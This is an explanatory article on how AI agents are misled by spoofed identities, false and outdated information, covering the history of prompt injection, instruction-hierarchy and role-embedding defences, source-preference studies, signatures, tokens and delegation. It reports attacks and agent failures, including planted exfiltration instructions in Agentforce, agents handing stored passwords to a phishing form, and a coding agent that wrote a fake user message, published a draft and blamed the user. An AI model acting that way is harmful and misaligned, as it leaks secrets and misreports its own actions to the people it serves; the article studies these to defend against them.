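# Authenticity and reliability of data supplied to AI agents: spoofed identities, false information and outdated information

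## What an AI agent is told, and three things that can be wrong with it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as email, search, a browser or a payment system. It acts on its user's requests, the web pages it opens and the records its owner keeps. A false statement usually leads a chatbot to give a false answer at worst, but it may lead an agent to pay the wrong account or delete the wrong file. Attackers exploit this, but honest mistakes and outdated information can do the same damage. Developers and researchers disagree about how to guard against these problems.

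### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software supplies its input and carries out its requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the user types a request, the software sends it to the model along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a reply for the user.

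A model's context is all the text it has available when it decides its next step. Each new context in the cycle begins with an exact copy of the old one, and when the user writes again, the earlier messages and tool results are included with the new message. A false statement that entered at the third step is therefore normally still there at the thirtieth. However, every model has a maximum context length, and once a conversation passes a certain size, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. In an early version, this was a summary that the model wrote. A summary can easily keep a fact but omit where it came from.

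Information enters the context by several routes. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, lists user commands, retrieved documents, tool responses, sensor readings and messages from other agents. Other routes are stored memory, which consists of notes that the software saves from one conversation and brings back in another, and the descriptions of the tools themselves. In Codex, these descriptions can come from outside servers and, as Bolin mentions, can change in the middle of a conversation.

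A single task may use most of the routes by which information reaches an agent. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plans a trip to Beijing. It takes the user's request, looks up the weather online, splits the job into parts, finds other agents on the internet to book the ticket and the hotel, and combines their answers. The agent also draws on what its model learned in training, which covers nothing after the training ended.

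Unlike a clerk, who gets letters by post and orders from a manager in person, an AI model receives everything through one channel. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how software converts messages, tool calls and tool outputs into a single stream of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. To keep the parts distinct, the software marks the boundaries of each message and adds a role, a label that identifies that part of the context as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. Only the formatting software can insert genuine markers. If someone types the same characters into an email, the software breaks them up into ordinary text.

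A model could in principle always tell who is speaking by finding the last genuine marker and reading the label beside it. But models also rely on style and wording, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that style dominates when it conflicts with the label.

Even when the model reads a role label correctly, the label shows only where the software put the text. Codex, for example, also uses the "user" role for a description of the working folder, which the software writes, and for instructions that it gathers from several places. The person at the keyboard may not have typed any of this text.

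### Who sent this, is it true, is it still true?

One can ask who sent any item in an AI agent's context, whether it is true, and whether it is still true. A good answer to one of these questions is little help in answering the others.

A principal is a person, organisation or program whose identity and authority a system recognises. Identity spoofing makes a message or program falsely appear to come from a principal. Among agents, this can take very little effort. Hossain and colleagues observe that older distributed systems establish identity by cryptography, whereas agents often rely on the conversation and on descriptions of each other's roles, which anyone able to insert a message can imitate. A flaw in ServiceNow's platform showed that commercial software is also open to impersonation. Role spoofing is deception inside the model's context, where the model mistakes text from a tool or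 document for its user's words.

Attackers can also mislead an agent through its memory. According to *Is it my preference?* (2026), existing memory systems store and retrieve statements without regard to who made them. On a social platform for agents, an attacker can embed a preference in a nested conversation, and the victim's agent then stores it as its own user's preference. The preference might be real and up to date, but it belongs to someone else.

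This kind of error can occur without an attacker. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent for the five worst mistakes in a draft article. The agent listed them, then generated a message, written as if by a user, saying that the mistakes were intentional and the article should go out. It published the draft. When Dwyer questioned this, the agent said that Dwyer had written the message. It later corrected the article, and he lost nothing. Dwyer then collected similar reports from other people in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). He had blamed the surrounding software, but some of the reports involved other models and interfaces, so the cause remains unsettled. The evidence consists of anecdotes with screenshots, which don't show how often the fault occurs.

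A simpler example of the same error occurs in group settings. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants used around other people, reports that voice assistants can mistake a nearby or similar-sounding speaker for the main user, which lets a bystander change a request or get private information. This can happen even when what the bystander says is true and current.

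Information can be false even when the sender is who he appears to be. *XYEval* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which the user's request included a misleading suggestion. Checking identity would not have helped, because the user was genuine. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, the agents tended to accept the suggestion almost at once. In successful runs, they mostly resisted it at the start, and either spotted the flaw immediately or gathered evidence against it from their tools. Sometimes an agent described the user's bad idea as its own hypothesis, which is the reverse of Dwyer's mix-up.

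Falsehood can also come from an attacker who plants false statements in an agent's memory or in the document collection it searches, as Hossain and colleagues describe. This could arguably be a failure of the first question instead, since the attacker is the true author of the entry. A clearer case of falsehood alone is a trader who lies about his goods today, in his own name and on his own website.

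Researchers have paid relatively little attention to corrupted memory and knowledge bases. Of the 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, only three dealt with them, while 56 dealt with attacks on an agent's input. The reviewers attribute this gap to what is easy to study rather than to where the danger lies.

The last question is whether the information is outdated, meaning that it was correct when someone recorded it but no longer is. Salesforce, whose Agentforce product runs agents on customer records, kept a list of web domains that its software treated as safe destinations for data. One entry was right when Salesforce added it, but the domain later expired. The Hacker News (2025) reported that anyone could have bought the domain for as little as $5, and that the security firm Noma had shown how to send sensitive data there. The attack also required Noma to plant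 instructions in a web form for the agent to find. Salesforce has since recovered the domain and enforced a list of trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

In everyday life, information is much more often out of date by accident than by someone's design. A user moves house, changes jobs or stops eating meat, and the agent's memory still holds the old fact. A model's knowledge from training also goes out of date unless a search brings in something newer. Outdated guidance contributed to an outage at Amazon.

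The three problems need to be told apart because they have very different remedies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent's answer mixes what the model learned in training with memory, documents and tool results, while the user sees only the finished text. Operators may then retrain a model when they should have isolated a bad memory, or blame the user for something that came in through a tool. If the agent explains its behaviour as a general habit of the model, the user cannot correct the outdated preference that caused it.

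### Indirect prompt injection

The best-known attack on agents, indirect prompt injection, mainly concerns the first question. An attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model will carry them out as if they came from someone with the right to give them.

The idea grew out of a simpler one, which Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, traces to Jon Cefalu, who reported the weakness privately to OpenAI in May 2022, and to Riley Goodside, who made it public that September. Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage was an instruction to ignore the request and produce a silly phrase, and the model produced the phrase. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection".

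Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of command code can make the database delete its records. A good defence is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but a reader told him that one OpenAI model already accepted the instruction and the input as separate items and still fell for the trick. Role markers label the parts of what a model receives, but the model still receives them as one stream. In April 2023 Willison added that a real separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

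In those first examples, the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) recognised that this person could instead be the victim. When a model fetches material for its user, anyone who can write something it is likely to fetch can send it instructions. The researchers showed this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser and responded to instructions there that the user could not see. An attacker could also send an email to a mailbox that an assistant reads. The attacker can hide the text in an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues compare a model that processes retrieved text to a computer that runs a stranger's code.

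They also noticed that search chatbots of the time made factual mistakes and then cited one another, so an error from one became a source for the next. This is a failure of truth that involves no attacker or planted instruction, so a defence against injection would not prevent it.

Models have improved a good deal since 2023, and their developers now train them to resist planted instructions. But in 2026, Edelman and colleagues could still get every model they tested to mistake text from a tool for a user's message.

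### An accounts agent

All three questions can arise in a single payment. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its bills, and the agent has an invoice from a packaging supplier. An email under the supplier's name gives new bank details, but the company's own supplier record, which a clerk entered a year ago, has the old ones. The agent is also supposed to check the invoice against the price per box on a public web page.

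The email may come from a fraudster. It may just as well come from the supplier's bookkeeper, who either mistyped a digit or gave correct details that became outdated when the supplier changed banks again. The record has a known author and was certainly correct once, so the doubt is whether it is still correct. The price list could be on an imitation of the supplier's site, contain a misprint, or date from last season.

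The case is hard because the email and the record contradict each other, and two explanations fit equally well. Either the supplier has changed banks and the record is out of date, or it has not and the email is a fraud. Reading the two texts more closely will not settle it, because a competent fraudster writes what the bookkeeper would have written. The fraudster can send the same ordinary business request that would go to a human clerk, with no hidden instruction for the model, so a filter that caught every disguised command could still let it through. If the agent ignored all such emails, it would go on sending money to an account that the supplier may have closed.

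People who work on the problem propose four kinds of safeguard. Some would train the model to rank instructions by source, with a developer's above a user's and a user's above anything that arrives through a tool. Others want proof of identity from outside the model, such as a signature that a fraudster cannot forge, so that the agent need not guess who wrote an email. Another group would attach dates and expiry rules to information, so that the agent has to recheck a year-old bank record before moving any money. Others assume that false information will sometimes get through anyway and would limit its effects, for instance by never letting an email alone redirect a payment.

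## The case for teaching the model to judge its sources

Most of what an agent reads is unsigned. Web pages, scanned invoices, forwarded emails and product reviews rarely carry proof of origin that a program can check, and the people who write them have little reason to add it for someone else's software. Advocates of teaching the model to judge its sources start from this problem. Whatever other checks an operator installs, the model reads every item and chooses the next step, so it has to work out who is speaking and how much to rely on what they say, as human clerks routinely do with unsigned letters.

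An agent forbidden to act on anything it reads through a tool would be safer, but it could do very little. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web page that tells visitors where to click for a basketball score. This instruction comes from a stranger, but an agent looking for the score should follow it. Distinguishing it from a planted instruction requires understanding what the user wants, and the model is better placed to do that than a filter that looks for suspicious phrases.

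### Ranking instructions by their source

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program has full control of the machine. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different privileges, and the instruction hierarchy does the same for text. The developer's standing instructions rank first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and text from tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is consistent with those above it. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but not sell a car for a dollar. When instructions conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked one, or refuse if it cannot continue without it.

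The researchers built two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they had a language model write a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. They placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

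The researchers made separate training examples for web browsing. They took existing browsing sessions and trained a second model to plant instructions in the search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the first model. They treated the answer from before the instructions were planted as correct. For these examples, they assumed that a model should never follow instructions on a web page, so the model they trained did not learn to handle cases like the basketball page.

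The researchers applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the result with a version that had the same general training but no hierarchy examples. Resistance to attacks rose on all the main tests, by up to 63% for attempts to extract the developer's instructions. It also rose by up to 34% on attacks left out of the training, such as instructions planted in the output of tools other than the browser. Only describing the ranking in the standing instructions worked much less well. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks.

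These scores don't show what the model had learned. The attacks in the prompt injection tests always came from a low-ranked role, so a model could do well by recognising how attacks sound, regardless of who sent them. To check for this, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, rebuilt the training data from the published method, trained a GPT-3.5 model on it and had it play chatbots with a rule about what to refuse. They then added a sentence telling the chatbot to drop the rule. The model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% of the time when it was in the developer's own instructions, although the developer is entitled to lift the rule. Before the training, the figures had been 100% and 74%.

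In this test, hierarchy training made the model less sensitive to who was speaking. The test used only 50 cases, and developers rarely state a rule and cancel it in the same message, so refusal may sometimes have been reasonable. But the original model's drop in refusals from 100% to 74% suggests that it attended to the role, and the trained model showed almost no such drop.

OpenAI later tried harder to prevent such shortcuts. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses four ranks, with OpenAI's own system instructions above the developer's, and states the rule exactly. The rule starts with the set of all possible replies and goes through the roles from the highest rank down. If any replies still in the set satisfy a role's instructions, only those remain. If none do, the set stays the same and that role's instructions are disregarded.

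The training tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict between higher-ranked and lower-ranked messages. The higher-ranked message might tell the model to include a certain word or never to reveal a PIN, and a short Python program checks whether the reply complies. An attacking model writes the lower-ranked message, testing drafts on the model in training and revising them within a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then receives a reward if its reply passes the Python check, and as it improves, the attacker has to find harder messages. Some requests only look forbidden, such as one for a password that the developer has declared public, and the model fails these tasks if it refuses.

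This training raised the average resistance of GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. The score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal collection of instructions planted in tool results, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test.

A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who adapts. Guo and colleagues therefore paid 127 people to attack the models and offered a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, or 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked the replies. They made about 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original. When the researchers trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacking model's success rate started low and rose throughout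 training.

The training also had drawbacks. The model's replies won 66% of comparisons with those of o1, an older OpenAI model, down from 71%, and a measure of user preference fell from 46% to 40%. Including tasks that only look forbidden helped limit the losses, since the model's average helpfulness score dropped from 77% to 61% when the researchers left them out.

Four ranks may be too few for a commercial agent, and some breaches are worse than others. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five ranks and weights training by the severity of each breach, so that a tool result that overrides a platform's safety rule counts more than a minor conflict between lower ranks.

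### Marking roles more firmly

After all of this training, the input is still a single stream of tokens with a few markers at the boundaries. In the middle of a long document, the nearest marker may be thousands of tokens away. Some researchers have therefore changed the model's design to make each token's role easier to identify.

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second list that depends only on where the token comes from. There are four of these lists, one each for the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, outside data and the model's own output. The word "pay" therefore enters the model as different numbers depending on whether it comes from the user or from a web page. The model learns the four lists during training, and they add almost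 nothing to its size.

Wu and colleagues tested this on Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters. In one test, the data contained hidden instructions to write the word "hacked". After training on ordinary examples, the larger model resisted 66% of these attacks with role embeddings and 51% without. In the hardest attack, the data contained a fake finished answer followed by a new request. The model resisted this 40% of the time with role embeddings and 7% with special markers alone.

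Role embeddings helped less once the training included attacks. The model with special markers then already resisted 99% of attacks like those it had trained on, and the embeddings helped mainly against unfamiliar variations, raising resistance from 83% to 90%. The researchers did not test conversations of more than one turn, although agents work that way, and they report that the method gives limited protection against attackers who adapt. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the method by adding a second set of learned numbers for each role.

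Wang and colleagues instead changed the position numbers, which tell a model where each token stands in the text, after finding that small models use crude shortcuts to identify roles. They had trained Llama and Gemma models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on examples in which the user's text could be either data or a task. Swapping the developer's text with the user's then hardly changed the replies, because the models were identifying the instruction by the type of task. Training on swapped examples fixed this but exposed a second shortcut, in which the models treated whatever came first as the developer's instruction. In one test, putting a few harmless sentences before the real instruction cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%.

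Their remedy skips 256 or 512 position numbers between the developer's text and the user's, so that the two parts look far apart to the model. With the first set of training examples, the gap raised Llama's resistance to attempts to extract secret text from 33% to 62%, but its resistance to attempts to take over its task rose only from 33% to 37%. Training on the swapped examples had a larger effect, raising resistance to 96% and 72%. When combined with those examples, the gap was more useful and also weakened the model's habit of obeying whatever came first. Performance on ordinary requests barely changed. The experiments covered only the developer and user roles, but an agent most needs to tell its user from its tools.

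The most thorough redesign, in *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), feeds the text of each role to the model through a separate stream instead of a single shared one. The paper compares single-stream and multi-stream versions of two Qwen models, with 7 and 4 billion parameters. Both versions received the same training, which included no attacks. Fewer attacks succeeded against the multi-stream versions on nearly every test.

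These experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, almost certainly far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Edelman and colleagues note that none of the three designs was tested on text that imitates the software's own role markers. A company that rents a model from a laboratory also cannot make such changes itself.

### How models weigh named sources

Role labels put a government notice and an anonymous comment on the same level, because both arrive through a tool. To choose between them, the model needs some sense of which sources deserve belief, and models do have one. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when two sources contradicted each other on a fact, models overall ranked governments above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Models also favoured the more popular of two sources of the same kind.

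Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, studied source preferences in 12 models by showing them pairs of items with the same meaning but different sources. Some of the preferences were sensible. The models chose a paper labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but 19% when it was about computer vision.

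However, the source label could outweigh the content. For each of 3,855 news events, the researchers gave each model three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When they swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices shifted noticeably. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preference and sometimes strengthened it.

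Agents that search for themselves behave similarly. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. The agents searched the web and chose from up to ten results. A separate model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, rotating each list so that every result appeared in every position. They then calculated how much more or less often an agent chose a given site than an average one. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three areas, and the models largely agreed on which. For example, ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

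The preference could leave the user with a worse result. Song and colleagues examined pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other, counting only cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two. The typical agent chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from an avoided site. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both results came from sites it neither favoured nor avoided.

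A shopper may have good reasons to prefer a well-known site, such as easier returns, that a list of requirements does not capture. But when the researchers swapped the source labels on two products and left the descriptions unchanged, a favoured label alone raised the chance of selection by 19 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model.

Training that rewards the right choices can produce such a preference. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to choose the product that better met a request. In one version, the better product came from a particular shop 80% of the time. The models kept applying this pattern where it no longer helped, choosing that shop's product in 70% to 75% of later cases where both products were equally good. When the better product came equally often from either shop in training, the models chose each shop about half the time.

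Some agents also use a shop's reputation to fill in missing information. When a product description omitted the price, they reasoned that a favoured shop is usually cheap. Adding the same price to both products weakened the preference in all five models tested. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference, but telling them that the other shop was usually cheap did. Similarly, when Khan and colleagues told one model to put price first when choosing between Amazon sellers, it chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. It seems easier to give a model something to look for than to make it disregard a name.

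A model's sense of which sources are reliable is useful only if the source is who it appears to be. Anyone can write a name, and a document planted under a respected one would benefit from its reputation. Khan and colleagues warn that models also trust names and addresses that look like the original, which could help an impostor. Models can also miss the real source. One chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its genuine social media handle.

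### The supplier's email

The accounts agent has an email with new bank details and a supplier record with the old ones. Wallace and colleagues use a simpler email to illustrate the hierarchy. In it, Bob suggests a meeting at ten, then orders the assistant to forward him the whole inbox. A well-trained model should use the suggestion and ignore the order. The new bank details, like the suggestion, look like ordinary information for the agent to use.

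The email might also ask the company to use the new account from now on. Guo and colleagues' rule does not clearly stop the agent from complying. The user told the agent to pay the invoice, and paying into the new account would be one way to do that. Because the two instructions are compatible, the agent should follow the lower-ranked one too. The stricter training of 2024 would teach the model to ignore the request because it arrived through a tool. But the fraudster could leave out the request and just state that the details have changed.

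The model therefore has to consider more than the rank of the text. The supplier's name in the email is not evidence of who sent it, because the sender wrote that too. The new details also need more scrutiny than a new telephone extension would, because they determine who receives the money. The agent could compare the sender's address with earlier correspondence and check which account the invoice gives. A mismatch would be a reason for suspicion, but a match would not prove the email genuine, since the fraudster may have broken into the supplier's real mailbox. The model must also avoid using the supplier's reputation in place of missing evidence, as the shopping agents did with missing prices. Years of reliable deliveries are not evidence of who wrote this email. A model that reasoned well would conclude that it could not tell whether the email was genuine, hold the payment and ask someone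 to ring the supplier on a number from the company's older records.

None of the hierarchy training described here directly rewards that conclusion. The Python checks reward a model for following a rule that someone has already written. The company could write a rule, such as one that forbids the agent to change bank details on the basis of an email, and a model with this training should follow it more reliably. This is probably the most useful thing hierarchy training offers the accounts department, but it works only for dangers that somebody foresaw. The paid attackers still got the trained model to break its rules in about one task in nine. However, they could see its replies and try dozens of times, while a fraudster who writes to an accounts department usually gets less feedback.

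## The case for proving identity outside the model

Even a careful model cannot tell who sent the supplier's email, so specialists in computer identity conclude that the sender's identity should be checked outside the model. They treat a name in a message as only a claim and want source authentication, which means using a method the sender cannot fake to check that a message comes from the party it names. Ordinary software can do this before the model sees the message, much as a web browser checks a bank's site before showing the login page.

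A program that checks a signature always gives the same answer to the same input, and urgent or flattering wording doesn't affect it. Models are less predictable. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests in which the security company Okta tried to trick agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source platform. One agent, asked only to fill in a form for a fictitious business, entered all its stored passwords and access keys into a visible field. Another gave the researchers a token that renews access to an account, and only then warned that someone should cancel it. Okta sells identity systems, and a few failures don't show how often agents behave this way, but an agent can't reveal a password it never received.

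The same reasoning applies to what an agent may read. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises advice from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. If a company instructs its agent to show employees only the records they are cleared to see, someone can use prompts to make it reveal others. They recommend applying the employee's permissions to the search itself, so that forbidden records never enter the model's context.

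In the accounts department, the company's mail software would check the signature on the supplier's email and record the result where the payment software can read it. The result should not pass only through the model's context, because a fraudster could write "signature verified" in the email and the model might mistake it for the real result.

### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The supplier keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign an email, the supplier's software computes a short fingerprint of the text and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The company's software then checks the signature against the text and the public key. If anyone changes a single digit of the account number, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. With a sound scheme, nobody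 knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key.

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this text. To link the key to a name, the company needs another source. This could be a certificate, which is a statement of whose key it is, signed by an organisation the company trusts. Or the company could record the supplier's key when it first takes the supplier on. If a clerk records a fraudster's key by mistake, every later check will accept the fraudster's messages as the supplier's.

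Much ordinary email already carries a signature under a standard called DKIM, but the signature belongs to an internet domain rather than a person. The domain's mail system signs outgoing messages, and the domain's owner publishes the public key in the directory that computers use to look up internet addresses. A valid signature from the supplier's domain therefore rules out a stranger who typed the supplier's address into the "from" line, but not an intruder who has taken over the bookkeeper's mailbox, because the mail system signs the intruder's messages too.

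### Tokens that work for anyone, and tokens tied to a key

An agent also has to prove that it is allowed to use the systems it works with. It does this with a credential, which is a secret or signed token that identifies a program or shows what it is allowed to do. For example, if a company wants an agent to read its customer records, an administrator can approve the connection once under OAuth, the usual standard. The record system then issues a token that the agent's software sends with every request, so nobody has to give the agent a password.

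Most of these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, like a train ticket without a name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, that such tokens do not prove identity. Neither do API keys, the fixed strings that many online services accept in place of a login. Developers like both because they are quick to set up, and often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents add to the danger by carrying them across many tools and networks.

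Drift is an AI sales chat agent made by Salesloft, and its customers had connected it to their Salesforce records. According to Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, attackers stole the tokens for these connections in August 2025 and used them to copy data from more than 700 organisations. They then searched the data for more credentials. They didn't have to deceive a model, because Salesforce's systems accepted the tokens as if Drift had sent them. Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, also blames Drift's broad access, which customers had rarely reviewed.

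A token tied to a key is harder to misuse. Under the DPoP standard, the agent's software creates a key pair, and the service that issues the token writes a fingerprint of the public key into it. With each request, the software sends a statement signed with the private key that gives the address it is contacting, the type of request, the time and a unique identifier. The receiving service checks that the key used to sign the statement matches the fingerprint in the token. A thief who copies the token but not the private key cannot produce this statement.

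NIST holds that DPoP can prevent harm from many kinds of token theft, but it would not necessarily have protected Drift's customers. Salesloft reported that the attackers had got into Drift's cloud environment, where they might have found the private keys beside the tokens. The keys would have needed separate protection, for example in a hardware device that signs statements without releasing the key. Even then, intruders who controlled Drift's software could have used the device to sign statements while they remained inside. Tokens that expired within minutes and gave access to fewer records would have reduced the loss in either case.

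### The confused deputy

An agent with a secure credential can still serve the wrong person. Norm Hardy described a case of this in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators let it write to files there. The same folder held the company's billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to put debugging information, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file because it had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

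The customer could not modify the billing file, but the compiler could, because it had authority from Tymshare as well as from the customer. Its request did not indicate which authority it was using. Security specialists took the term "confused deputy" from Hardy's story to describe a program that is induced to use its legitimate authority for a party who lacks it. Verifying that the request came from the compiler would not have helped, because the compiler had in fact sent it.

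Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and customers had none for the billing file. The compiler would have written its statistics using a separate capability that Tymshare had given it for that purpose.

Agents create the same problem as the compiler, on a larger scale. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments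 through the agent. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted agent's usual work, so the company is slow to notice.

Delegation addresses part of this problem by giving an agent limited authority to act for someone, in a form others can check. Token exchange, a 2020 extension to OAuth, defines a token that can name both the subject, for whom the work is done, and the actor, who does it. If an employee named Alice starts the accounts agent, the token can name Alice as the subject and the agent as the actor. It can also specify which service it is for, what it permits and when it expires. The issuer signs the whole token, so the agent cannot change any of this.

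The payment system can then require that both parties have permission. For example, Alice might be allowed to approve payments up to €5,000 and edit supplier records, while the agent may only prepare payments. A request from the agent to edit a supplier record would fail even though Alice could do it herself, and a payment of €8,000 would fail because it exceeds Alice's limit. At Tymshare, the compiler would have presented the customer's authority when it opened the debugging file, and the operating system would have refused. The token only supplies the names, so the payment system has to apply the rule.

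Many companies let agents log in as their users. NIST warns that the records then don't show whether a user did something or an agent did it in the user's name. It wants every agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Kotz reports that two industry coalitions gave NIST similar advice and also called for records that separate what the human intended from what the agent did.

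Delegation becomes more complicated when one agent, called an orchestrator, hands out parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. Each time a subagent takes over, the token can list it as the current actor and keep the earlier actors in a nested list. Under the 2020 standard, a service should base its decision on the subject and the current actor, and treat the earlier actors as information only. A newer proposal, Transaction Tokens, would carry details of the original request along the whole chain. NIST hopes this will help ensure that authority shrinks as it passes from one agent to the next.

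Delegation works less well against indirect prompt injection. The operating system could have looked up the permissions of Tymshare's customer because he had an account, but the fraudster who emails the accounts agent has no account. If he persuades the agent to prepare a payment of €4,000, the payment system receives a valid request from the agent on behalf of Alice, within the limits of both. The token limits what the fraudster can obtain but doesn't show that he is involved.

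### What a signed message entitles an agent to believe

*A Logic of Authentication* (1989), by Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham, provided a way to work out exactly what follows from a signed message. The logic was a tool for examining the exchanges by which computers prove their identities to one another. It assigns beliefs to each principal, where a belief is a statement that the principal is entitled to rely on. It has three main rules.

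The message-meaning rule concerns who sent a statement. If a principal believes that a key belongs to the supplier and sees a statement signed with that key, it may believe that the supplier once made that statement, possibly years ago.

Under the nonce-verification rule, if a principal believes that the supplier once said something and that the message is recent, it may believe that the supplier still believes it. A nonce is a number used only once. If a reply contains a nonce that the company has just sent out, the reply cannot be a copy of an old message.

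Under the jurisdiction rule, if a principal believes that the supplier is an authority on a matter, and that the supplier believes a statement about it, the principal may believe the statement too. In the exchanges that Burrows and his colleagues studied, the authority was often a server that created new keys for other computers, which had to trust that the keys were good.

Suppose the company asks its supplier to confirm its bank details and includes a nonce, N, in the request. The supplier replies with a signed email containing N and the statement X, "our account number is 4417". The accounts agent, or the software that checks its mail, can then reason as follows:

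1. The agent believes that key K belongs to the supplier. This is an assumption, based on the company's records.
2. The agent sees X and N together, signed with K.
3. From 1 and 2, by message meaning, the agent believes that the supplier once said X and N.
4. The agent believes that N is recent, because the company has only just created it. A message with a recent part is recent as a whole.
5. From 3 and 4, by nonce verification, the agent believes that the supplier believes X.
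6. The agent believes that the supplier has jurisdiction over X. This is another assumption.
7. From 5 and 6, by jurisdiction, the agent believes X.

A forger without the private key fails at step 2, and someone who resends an old email fails at step 4. But the email, the signature and the nonce don't support step 6. Without other evidence for that step, the agent has to stop at step 5, where it has good reason to think it knows what the supplier believes but can't conclude anything about the account.

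The assumption seems reasonable for bank details, since a supplier should know where it wants its money. It is less reasonable for other statements in the same email, such as a claim that the company's finance director has approved early payment. The signature is just as valid and the message just as recent, but the supplier is no authority on what the director has approved. The agent can accept that the supplier believes the claim, but should ask the director whether it is true.

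Somebody therefore has to decide who has jurisdiction over what, since a signature check cannot determine this. The company might accept the supplier's word on delivery dates, ask a bank who holds an account, and let only its own finance staff decide whether to start using new details. The decision can also depend on who within the supplier controls the key. If everyone in the supplier's sales office can sign with its key, a signature does not show that the message came from someone who handles the supplier's banking. Once these rules are set, ordinary software can enforce them.

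Step 5 also assumes that the supplier is sincere. Burrows, Abadi and Needham said that their logic did not deal with untrustworthy principals. A dishonest bookkeeper with access to the supplier's key could sign a false account number, and the agent would follow the same seven steps to a false conclusion.

### Identity schemes for agents

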